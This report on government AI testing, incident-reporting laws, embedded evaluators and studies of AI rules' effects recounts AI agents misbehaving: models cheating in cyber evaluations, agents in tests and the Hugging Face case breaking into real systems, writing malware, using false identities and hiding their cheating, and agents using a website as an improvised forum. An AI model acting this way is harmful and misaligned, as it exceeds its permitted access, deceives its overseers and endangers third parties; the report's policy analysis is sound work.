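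The UK, Singapore and Japan led a joint test of AI agents, described in the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The test covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, and was meant to improve testing methods more than to rank the agents. Singapore's institute helped lead it, and its website carries *Best Practice* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A government can do this kind of work on methods without any company giving it an unreleased model, so Singapore's part in the network contrasts with the British and American emphasis on early access.

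The guide followed a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It covers automated evaluations, in which software scores each answer without direct human judgement. The scorer is often a language model, as the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains. The network's members had already published a list of points of agreement and open questions, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

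Common methods are necessary because two competent teams can test the same model and get different results. When AISI allowed models more computing per task, it measured greater capability and a different apparent speed of progress. A later version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts instead of 3, and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a team that looked only at final scores could count cheating as success.

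Chance alone can produce a large gap. If a model would succeed in 45% of attempts in the long run, an institute that tests it ten times has about a 27% chance of seeing three successes or fewer, and about a 26% chance of seeing six or more. Two institutes could therefore report 3 out of 10 and 6 out of 10 for the same model even if they tested it identically. For the same reason, the improvement on "The Last Ones" alone doesn't prove that the later version of Mythos Preview was better, although its success on "Cooling Tower" makes this likely.

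The British and American institutes have also tested models together, including an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In July 2026 they published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed leading US models on cyber capability. The assessment appeared on AISI's website the month after the US administration stopped CAISI's own reports. Other governments give more weight to a joint conclusion than to one institute's result, but a joint conclusion can't show how closely the teams would have agreed if they had worked separately. To find out, the institutes in the network would each need to test the same version of a model, with the same computing budget and enough attempts, before seeing the others' scores.

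### Depending on companies and ministers

AISI's early access to models began to look less secure in September 2026. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although similar US organisations had received it. AISI had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release, but by late September Kelly (2026) was reporting in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI might not get new models from either company.

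British officials worried that US companies were becoming protectionist. Anthropic hadn't explained its decision, but problems with AISI's testing could also make a developer reasonably hesitate to send it a more powerful model. During AISI's cyber tests over the summer, 10 of the 122 AI systems targeted real websites instead of simulated ones, according to Eastern Eye. One wrote malicious software and used false identities to try to persuade software owners to install it. Nobody was harmed, but AISI admitted that it should not have given the systems unrestricted internet access without closer supervision, and it suspended further tests of Mythos. AISI has since voluntarily tightened its security and published reports on what went wrong.

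A testing institute can also become too close to the government it serves. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there. Supporters think this could bring CAISI more attention and money, but critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. The ban on publication strengthens the critics' case, because outsiders can't check whether anyone has altered unpublished results. CAISI's official tasks also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it will struggle to persuade other countries that its tests of American models are neutral.

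Governments could address withheld access by creating a legal right to test models. After the Hugging Face breach, a House of Commons committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still sufficient, in a letter published by the UK Parliament. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK. That would give AISI less leverage over a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to approved partners, and a company could respond by launching later in Britain. US law could reach American developers much more directly, but the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that would establish CAISI in law, would mainly let it continue its present work with a budget of up to $20 million.

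Without such a right, AISI could still test models after release, and it needs no permission to test those that anyone can download. In 2026 it found that the best downloadable models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Research on downloadable models would be much more current than the average medical study, but it would have come too late for the warning that ministers sent to businesses in April.

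## Information that AI companies supply to governments and researchers

Government testers can measure how a model behaves in their own tests, but the company that built it holds the records of how people use it and what went wrong during its development. Without disclosure requirements, companies choose what to reveal. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft patched the chatbot but never published a report on the cause. Voluntary disclosure may also be shrinking. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The average can also fall because the index covers different companies or its questions get harder.

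### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence is a reason to pass some rules rather than postpone them. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a fair reason to delay a ban, but it is a poor reason to delay a labelling rule, which costs less and gives regulators some of the information they would need to decide on a ban.

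The paper sets out 15 objectives of this kind. Among other things, governments could require developers to:

- register their most advanced models, even those they don't release
- assess the risks and have an independent body assess them too
- monitor how people use a model after its release and report on the effects
- document how much computing power they use and how they would shut a model down
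- report substantial incidents promptly.

According to the paper, in February 2025 the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place and five partly in place. The UK had only one, its testing institute.

Companies have a reason not to record the dangers of their products unless the law requires it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms against doing so, because an opposing lawyer could later use the documents in court. But a legal duty to report only the incidents a company finds may discourage it from looking very hard, so the rules need to require monitoring as well.

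In response to the objection about cost, Casper and colleagues argue that process rules are generally far less burdensome than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do the most burdensome tasks. They don't estimate the cost, and large companies' promises are weak evidence of what a small company can afford.

Lawmakers can deal with much of this by exempting small firms. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a crude measure of danger, but they think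 a mistake matters little when the result is some unnecessary paperwork. A threshold can also miss a dangerous model that took less computing power to train.

A more serious objection is that governments may collect reports and then not analyse them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence for future policy, but notes that one of the choices California still has to make is how to triage incident information. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) found that prominent AI rules can change over time but don't specify what information would prompt a change. For instance, it is unclear what the EU would have to learn before adding a use of AI to its high-risk list. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a defect, since no rule can anticipate everything. Even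 so, an agency will struggle to decide which reports to read first if it can't say what it would do with them.

Companies' information now reaches governments, researchers and the public through several channels.

| Channel | Who supplies it, and to whom | How fast | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU incident reports, most capable general-purpose models | Developer to the EU AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay" | No routine publication |
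| EU incident reports, high-risk systems | Provider to the national authority where the incident happened | 2, 10 or 15 days | No routine publication |
| California incident reports | Developer, or a member of the public, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Anonymised totals each year from 2027 |
| California risk summaries | Large developer to the same office | Normally every three months | Nothing; developers submit them confidentially |
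| EU information requests | Developer to the European Commission | By the deadline in the request | The subjects, but not the recipients |
| EU platform data | Very large platforms and search engines to approved researchers | By the date in the request | The research results |
| Incident databases | Journalists, researchers and the public to the database | No deadline | The recorded incidents |
| Embedded evaluators | Company to outside assessors working inside it | Continuing access | The assessors' reports, with redactions |

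### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a reporting template and made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies' lawyers slightly less reluctant to report incidents.

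A separate duty to report serious incidents, in Article 73, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns among the duty's purposes. The guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting* gives deadlines of 10 days after a death, 2 days for the most severe or widespread cases, and 15 days for the rest. A company may send an incomplete report and finish it later. However, the duty will apply to few systems for some time, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as Help Net Security reported.

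The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which DLA Piper (2025) lists as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Companies complain that many of these terms are vague. The definition fits a faulty medical device better than an AI agent that breaks into a company's servers and copies files.

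The incidents of 2026 tested the duty to report. OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Commission officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public knew. OpenAI told the public about its incident on 21 July, so the Commission must have heard about it within 12 days of the start of the attack, about two months before the UN panel's brief.

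OpenAI did not formally report every incident to the AI Office. In May its agents also targeted RubyGems, an online software library, and outside security researchers revealed this in September. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. OpenAI says that the agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. The company also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

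Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious" narrowly, which the law arguably allows. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. This gap weakens the early warning the Commission wants, because a failed break-in can reveal as much about a model as a successful one, even though it causes no harm. Aviation authorities have long collected reports of near misses for this reason. The Commission could ask AI companies for shorter reports of near misses, without implying that they had broken the law.

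### Critical safety incidents in California

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, a critical safety incident can be death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) gives the threshold for a catastrophic risk as 50 deaths, theft or damage above $1 billion, or the involvement of chemical or biological weapons.

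The form is short. The text of the law on Counsel Stack requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. This makes it easier to report quickly, but the state will need to ask further questions before it can learn much about causes. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, though a developer may set another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries could be more useful than the incident reports because they arrive even when nothing has gone wrong.

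Under SB 53, a company that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can seek. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law on the grounds that disclosure leaves companies room to experiment while the state builds rules around risks that have actually appeared. That defence depends on companies reporting those risks.

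California's official incident totals may not show how often AI agents break into computer systems. When the state sued OpenAI on 16 November, its attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Few of them are likely to have met the law's reporting threshold, because most break-ins injure nobody. Some might qualify as deception, since the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to hide that they were cheating. The total for 2026 could therefore be very low even if break-ins were frequent. No official totals are public yet, because the state will start publishing anonymised, aggregated information annually in 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025). The law also covers so few companies that the state may have to omit most of the useful detail to keep them anonymous.

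Both California and OpenAI want to broaden the state's AI safety law. In August OpenAI called for developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In November an expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended widening incident reporting and shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). These are recommendations, and the legislature doesn't return until 7 December.

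Two days is enough to warn other companies that a model has escaped, but rarely enough to find out why. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face breach more than six weeks after the attack began. If California adopts the shorter deadline, it should also let companies file an incomplete first report followed by a full one, as the EU does. Otherwise companies will guess at the causes or leave them out.

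New York and Illinois have laws that cover AI incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The same paper notes that published proposals for reporting systems conflict in their designs and goals. If each state defines an incident differently, nobody will be able to add their totals together.

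### The Commission's requests of August 2026

Incident reports depend on a company deciding that something is serious enough to report, whereas a request for information lets the regulator choose what to ask. The European Commission sent its first requests under the AI Act in late August 2026. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline, according to Mondaq.

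According to Mondaq, more than 30 companies received EU requests for information about copyright and training data. These companies had neither published the required summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. A separate set of requests, about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, went to some of the most advanced developers, but the Commission hasn't disclosed how many. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* also put the number of companies at more than 30 but linked the requests to the summer's incidents, which makes the safety inquiry sound larger than it may have been.

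Because the Commission named no recipients, outsiders can't tell which developers it left out. It has good reason to keep the answers confidential, since they may describe weaknesses in a company's security. Publishing the questions seems less likely to do harm, and it would let researchers and other regulators see what the Commission considers worth knowing and suggest what it has missed.

Requests also take officials' time, and they work best when officials already suspect something. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic detailed questions about escaped agents only after the incidents were public. It would have had little reason to ask about RubyGems before anyone told it that the agents had been there.

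### Researchers' access to platform data

Independent researchers gain little from incident reports or information requests. Their strongest legal right to company data comes from another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. To get data that isn't public, a researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The regulator then sends the request to the company.

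The company has 15 days to ask the regulator to change its request. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that handing them over would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information, such as trade secrets. The research must concern certain large-scale risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or effects on elections, or platforms' measures against them. Researchers must make their results available to the public for free. Article 40 also requires companies to let qualifying researchers use data that are already public, without a request from the regulator.

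Unlike incident reporting, this arrangement lets researchers study ordinary use as well as failures, and anyone can read the results. But it covers AI only when the AI is part of a very large platform or search engine. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act over sexually explicit images that users had made with its Grok tool, as Help Net Security reported. Researchers could ask X for data on how such images spread, but they have no right to request data from a developer whose chatbot falls outside that act, and the AI Act doesn't give them one.

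A similar right to data from the developers of widely used chatbots would help fill the gap Bommasani pointed out in data on what people use general-purpose models for. It would need stronger privacy protection than most platform research, because people tell chatbots things they would not post in public. Researchers could work with totals, or run their analysis on the company's computers without seeing individual conversations.

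### Why incident counts mislead

Public databases collect publicly reported AI incidents, mostly from press coverage and submissions. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's summary of Stanford's AI Index. An OECD monitor counted 435 in its highest month, at the start of 2026, and had recently averaged more than 300 a month, roughly as many as the other database records in a year. Both cover incidents worldwide, so the gap must come mostly from how each defines and finds them.

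A rising total is just as hard to interpret, because the number of reports equals the number of harms multiplied by the share reported. Suppose that AI systems cause 200 harms in one year and companies report half of them, or 100. The next year, after a new law takes effect, harms fall to 160 and companies report them all. Reports have risen by 60% even though harms have fallen by 20%, and a newspaper could easily present the law as a failure.

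| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | 200 | 160 | Down 20% |
| Share reported | 50% | 100% | Doubled |
| Reports | 100 | 160 | Up 60% |
| Hours of use | 10 million | 20 million | Doubled |
| Reports per million hours | 10 | 8 | Down 20% |
| Harms per million hours | 20 | 8 | Down 60% |

The last three rows add a measure of how much people used the systems. Dividing reports by hours of use corrects for growth in use, and in this example it shows the correct direction of change. But it greatly understates the improvement because it can't correct for harms that nobody reported in the first year. If use had stayed at 10 million hours, reports per million hours would have risen from 10 to 16, which is the wrong direction.

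Auditors could estimate the share of harms that a company doesn't report by searching a random sample of its logs for harms and checking how many it had reported. If they found 40 harms in the first year's logs and the company had reported 20 of them, they would estimate that it reports about half, so its 100 reports that year would imply about 200 harms. With only 40 cases, though, the true share reported could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%, and the total anywhere from about 150 to 290. That range includes the second year's 160, so the auditors would need a larger sample to be confident that the number of harms had fallen.

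After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx. The number of known incidents rose because the company searched for them, not because its models had suddenly become more dangerous. The results also give a rate of about two known break-ins per 100,000 test runs. This rate doesn't cover customers' use, and it includes only break-ins the company could detect.

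Governments could ask every AI company to use the same definition of an incident, to report the number of runs or hours of use that each incident total covers, and to describe how it searched for incidents. They would still need someone independent to check the answers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could check some of the information that companies supply. They are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's, so they can see records and talk to staff instead of testing only the finished model. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

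OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

Rights over redaction, delay and scope matter more than the number of evaluators. A redaction may protect a real secret, such as a security weakness, or it may remove detail readers need to judge a finding. Evaluators could reduce this problem by marking every redaction and saying whether they agree it was necessary. A delayed report may describe a model the company has already replaced. An agreed scope can matter even more, because an evaluator invited to study a company's safeguards may not be free to check its incident logs.

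Anthropic compares its arrangement to US bank regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks. But those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't remove them. METR has no such legal power. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. METR now works inside both companies, so it can compare them, but its judgement also affects much of what outsiders learn about either.

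California has begun to give this work a legal basis. Newsom has signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The expert group wants the state to license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or lack the expertise, and consider assigning evaluations itself instead of letting companies choose their auditors. Assignment would address the pressure that Saurous described, since auditors would no longer need a company's goodwill to get their next job. The state would then need its own staff to judge the quality of audits.

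## Research on the effects of AI rules

Governments can learn more about AI companies from incident reports and embedded evaluators, but not whether their rules have made anything better. That requires estimating what would have happened without the rule, which researchers call the counterfactual. Studies of what a rule changed, done after it takes effect, are called ex-post evaluations, and they are rare for AI.

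The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted over 40 types of instrument for governing AI and concluded in July 2026 that the evidence of their real-world effectiveness "remains thin". Some types have no way of measuring results, and others measure only inputs, such as money or training. The panel warned that without better measurement, governance could become symbolic. It has listed evaluating these instruments as a possible subject for a future brief.

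Governments also change their rules before researchers have had time to study them. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) describes how a 2024 US federal memorandum required agencies to notify people about AI and let them opt out, and how its April 2025 replacement removed both requirements. Researchers had at most 16 months to study them. Colorado replaced its whole AI Act in May 2026.

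### Four questions about a rule

"Does it work?" is really four questions, and a study that answers one of them may say nothing about the others. New York City's Local Law 144, which governs software that employers use to choose staff, shows the difference. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within a year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees receive certain notices. An evaluator could ask:

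- Did employers obey? They did if those that use the tools published audits and sent notices.
- Did their conduct change? An employer might fix a biased tool, replace it, or publish the audit and carry on as before.
- Did harm change? The harm here is that people lose jobs because of their race or sex.
- What did the law cost? The bill includes audit fees and staff time, and also any good hires lost because employers gave up useful software.

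An employer can comply fully with this law without changing how it treats any candidate, because the law requires it to publish the audit but not to act on it. Harm can also fall for reasons unrelated to the law. Most research on AI rules so far examines whether companies comply, because outsiders can check whether a document exists but can seldom see how a company makes decisions.

Researchers can examine how a rule is designed before its outcomes are known. For any instrument, Gaikwad and colleagues ask who is affected, what harm it tracks, where a person can complain and who has authority to put things right. They read 49 documents from 19 US states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. In North Carolina, agencies have a duty to tell people about AI, but nobody has a right to enforce it. Researchers can use this method to identify a rule that is unlikely to help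 anyone, but not to show that a well-designed rule does help.

### Did employers obey New York's hiring law?

A compliance audit is the simplest study design. The researcher picks a set of organisations, checks each against the rule's requirements and counts how many meet them. In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had students look up 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

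That is under 5%, but the other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some employers don't use such software. Others may have decided that theirs falls outside the legal definition, a judgement the law leaves to them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) attributes the law's limited effect to this discretion, which researchers call null compliance. Outsiders can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that the law doesn't cover. So the study shows that job applicants rarely saw an audit, but not how often employers broke the law.

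In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city agency's enforcement of the law "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints and reviewed compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the agency had found one.

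The 17 violations are only possible ones, and 32 companies is a small sample. Even if the auditors had chosen the companies at random, the true share with possible violations could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 69%. But the gap between the auditors' 17 and the agency's one is too large to be due to chance. An official relying on the agency's figure would have thought nearly every company was complying.

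The public may also learn very little from a published audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The audits report impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often, so 1 means equal selection rates. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* warns that the city's guidance appears to let a vendor merge data from several employers and many kinds of job, which can hide bias completely.

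Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. For the first job, the software selects 50 men and 25 women, an impact ratio of 0.5 for women. For the second, it selects 25 men and 50 women, an impact ratio of 0.5 for men. When the two jobs are combined, the software has selected 75 of 200 applicants of each sex, a ratio of 1. The employer has obeyed the law and the software's audit shows no disparity, so a compliance audit would record a success even though the software is strongly biased in both jobs.

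### Scoring companies against their promises

Where no law applies, researchers can judge a company against its own promises. They turn each promise into criteria and score the company on public evidence that it has met them. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies this way on their voluntary commitments to the White House. The average score was just over half, and the average for protecting model weights was 17%. Because the scores depend on what companies disclose, a company that protects its weights well but doesn't say so scores badly. This is a serious weakness in assessing security, since companies may have good reason not to disclose their protections.

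Researchers have studied companies' safety frameworks, which describe how a company will judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, in a similar way. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that one assessment scored twelve companies against 65 criteria. But such a score describes a single version, and companies keep rewriting their frameworks. Zhu therefore collected every public version from the twelve companies and tracked 710 commitments across twelve revisions. For each important change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would have learned of it.

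In 64% of material changes, the company did not say in its account that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Under a more lenient test, which gives credit for mentioning the general type of commitment, the figure was 30%. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less open about these. Under the stricter test, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

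The study measures what companies wrote, so it cannot show whether a company continued a practice after dropping the promise, or ignored a promise that stayed in its documents. The coding also needs confirmation, because no second person coded the material independently. A language model from Anthropic's Claude family coded the documents first, including Anthropic's own, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries individually. The reliability tests also used models, which mostly agreed with one another but could share the same mistakes.

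*Silent Revision* also offers a little evidence about California's SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish a modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework that promises a changelog and justifications within 30 days, in almost the same words as the statute. The law seems to have changed Anthropic's conduct, but the company was already publishing marked-up versions of its main safety policy, so it might have done something similar anyway. Anthropic has also withdrawn the three earlier versions of the compliance framework, so readers can see the changes it lists but can't verify them.

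Zhu argues that the law is wrong to require a justification, which explains why a company changed its framework, when readers need a list of what it changed. This seems right, and a company could produce such a list with almost no effort.

### Early studies of the EU AI Act and labelling rules

Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, looked for signs that the EU AI Act had affected developers who share models on Hugging Face. They gathered material up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission could begin to impose fines. The material consisted of about 4.2 million description pages, a million discussions and over 70 million records of file changes. Just over 1,500 of these items mentioned the Act. Two people sorted them by hand and agreed 96% of the time before discussing their differences.

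Most mentions of the Act on description pages were claims about compliance or about who was responsible for it, and some pages denied that the Act applied. Few explained how the developer had complied. In discussions, users reported alleged violations.

A low count of mentions is weak evidence that the Act has had little effect, because developers can comply without naming it and many of the models on the site fall outside its main duties. The researchers also excluded anything not in English, which is a weakness because the law applies in 27 countries. The most important limitation is that the study covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether developers mention the law more than they used to or document their models any better.

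A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate a rule's effects from those of other changes over the same period. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found description pages for 66% of models, and they cite a study from before the Act's duties applied in which fewer than half of models had one. This difference doesn't prove that the Act improved documentation, because many other things changed on the site over the same years. The newer figure also shows only that a file exists, and the file may be empty.

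*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) sets out a stricter test, a scoring scheme for the training-data summaries that the Act requires. Each field is scored on whether it is filled in, relevant, accurate and consistent with the company's other documents. An outsider can tell whether a field is filled in, but checking its accuracy takes knowledge of the training data, which the company has usually kept secret.

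Outsiders can see more when the rules concern labels on AI-generated posts. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) audits Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube against EU law. It examines the platforms' conduct by comparing their written policies with the labels that actually appear on posts. A further study, of viewers, would be needed to find out whether the labels stop anyone from being deceived.

China has had detailed labelling rules since 1 September 2025. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), they require visible labels on certain synthetic content and hidden identifiers in the file, and they forbid people from maliciously removing labels. Published studies of the rules' effects are hard to find. The rules took effect nationwide on the same day, so researchers have no Chinese platform outside the rules to use as a comparison.

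### Separating a rule's effect from everything else

The usual way to find a counterfactual is to compare a group that the rule covers with a similar group that it doesn't. Suppose that harms from a type of AI product fall from 100 to 80 a year in a country that regulates it. Over the same period they fall from 100 to 90 in a country that doesn't, perhaps because the products improved. The rule did not prevent 20 harms, because about 10 would probably have gone away without it. The estimate is

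(100 − 80) − (100 − 90) = 20 − 10 = 10

and researchers call the method difference-in-differences. It rests on the parallel-trends assumption: without the rule, harm in the regulated country would have changed by the same amount as in the other country. The two countries don't need to start at the same level, but they do need to be moving in the same way.

Researchers can't prove the assumption that two groups would have kept moving together without a rule, but they can check whether the groups moved together before it. *Does Regulation Bite at Gateways* (2026), a study of an EU rule on cryptocurrency, compares exchanges that serve regulated markets with global ones. The two groups moved together before the exchanges dropped certain coins, and then diverged. This is encouraging, but the study's "before" period was only 15 days, and the trends might not have matched over a much longer one.

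The method is harder to use for AI rules. A company often sells one product worldwide. If it changes the product everywhere to satisfy the EU, harm falls in the comparison country too, and the rule's effect disappears from the estimate. This violates a second assumption, that the rule does not affect the comparison group. Companies also tend to comply before the official date, in which case the "before" figure already includes part of the effect. Both problems lead the method to underestimate the effect of a useful rule.

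Comparing countries can also overstate a rule's effect. Governments often regulate after a scandal, when companies are under pressure to improve anyway. In that case, harm would have fallen faster in the regulated country even without the rule.

| Situation | Harm under the rule | Harm elsewhere | Estimated reduction | True reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends are parallel | 100 to 80 | 100 to 90 | 10 | 10 |
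| Companies change the product worldwide | 100 to 80 | 100 to 80 | 0 | 10 |
| Companies comply early, so the baseline is already 94 | 94 to 80 | 100 to 90 | 4 | 10 |
| Harm would have fallen to 85 anyway | 100 to 80 | 100 to 90 | 10 | 5 |

The choice of scale also matters when the groups start at different levels. Suppose harms fall from 100 to 80 in the regulated country and from 50 to 45 in a smaller comparison country. In absolute numbers, the comparison country improved by 5, so the rule's estimated effect is 20 − 5 = 15 fewer harms. In percentage terms, it improved by 10%, which would have taken the regulated country from 100 to 90, so the estimate is 10 fewer harms. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results, or they may be tempted to pick the one that gives the larger estimate.

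Then there is chance. If the harms are separate incidents that occur independently, a count of 100 will vary by about 10 (its square root) from year to year for no reason at all. The standard error of the estimate combines all four counts:

√(100 + 80 + 100 + 90) ≈ 19

The 95% interval is therefore about 10 ± 38, which runs from 28 extra harms to 48 fewer. With so few incidents, researchers couldn't distinguish a rule that prevents a tenth of all harm from one that does nothing. For the interval to just exclude zero, each country would need about 15 times as many incidents, or roughly 1,500 a year at the start. That is about four times as many as the AI Incident Database recorded worldwide in 2025. Evaluators of AI rules will therefore often have to measure something more common than serious harm, such as near misses or faults in a sample of the system's answers. They also need a count that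 doesn't rise simply because a new rule requires more reporting.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban late that month, after OpenAI had responded to those concerns. Neighbouring countries kept access, so researchers could compare them with Italy in an early test of the effects of an AI rule. They used data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, which records the time of every public action.

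Three studies compared Italian programmers with others, and they reached three different results.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Main period | 2 working days before and after | 4 working days before and after | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after |
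| Main finding on output | Software releases fell by about half, then recovered | No overall change for experienced users; a short rise for others | Productivity fell by 6.4% |

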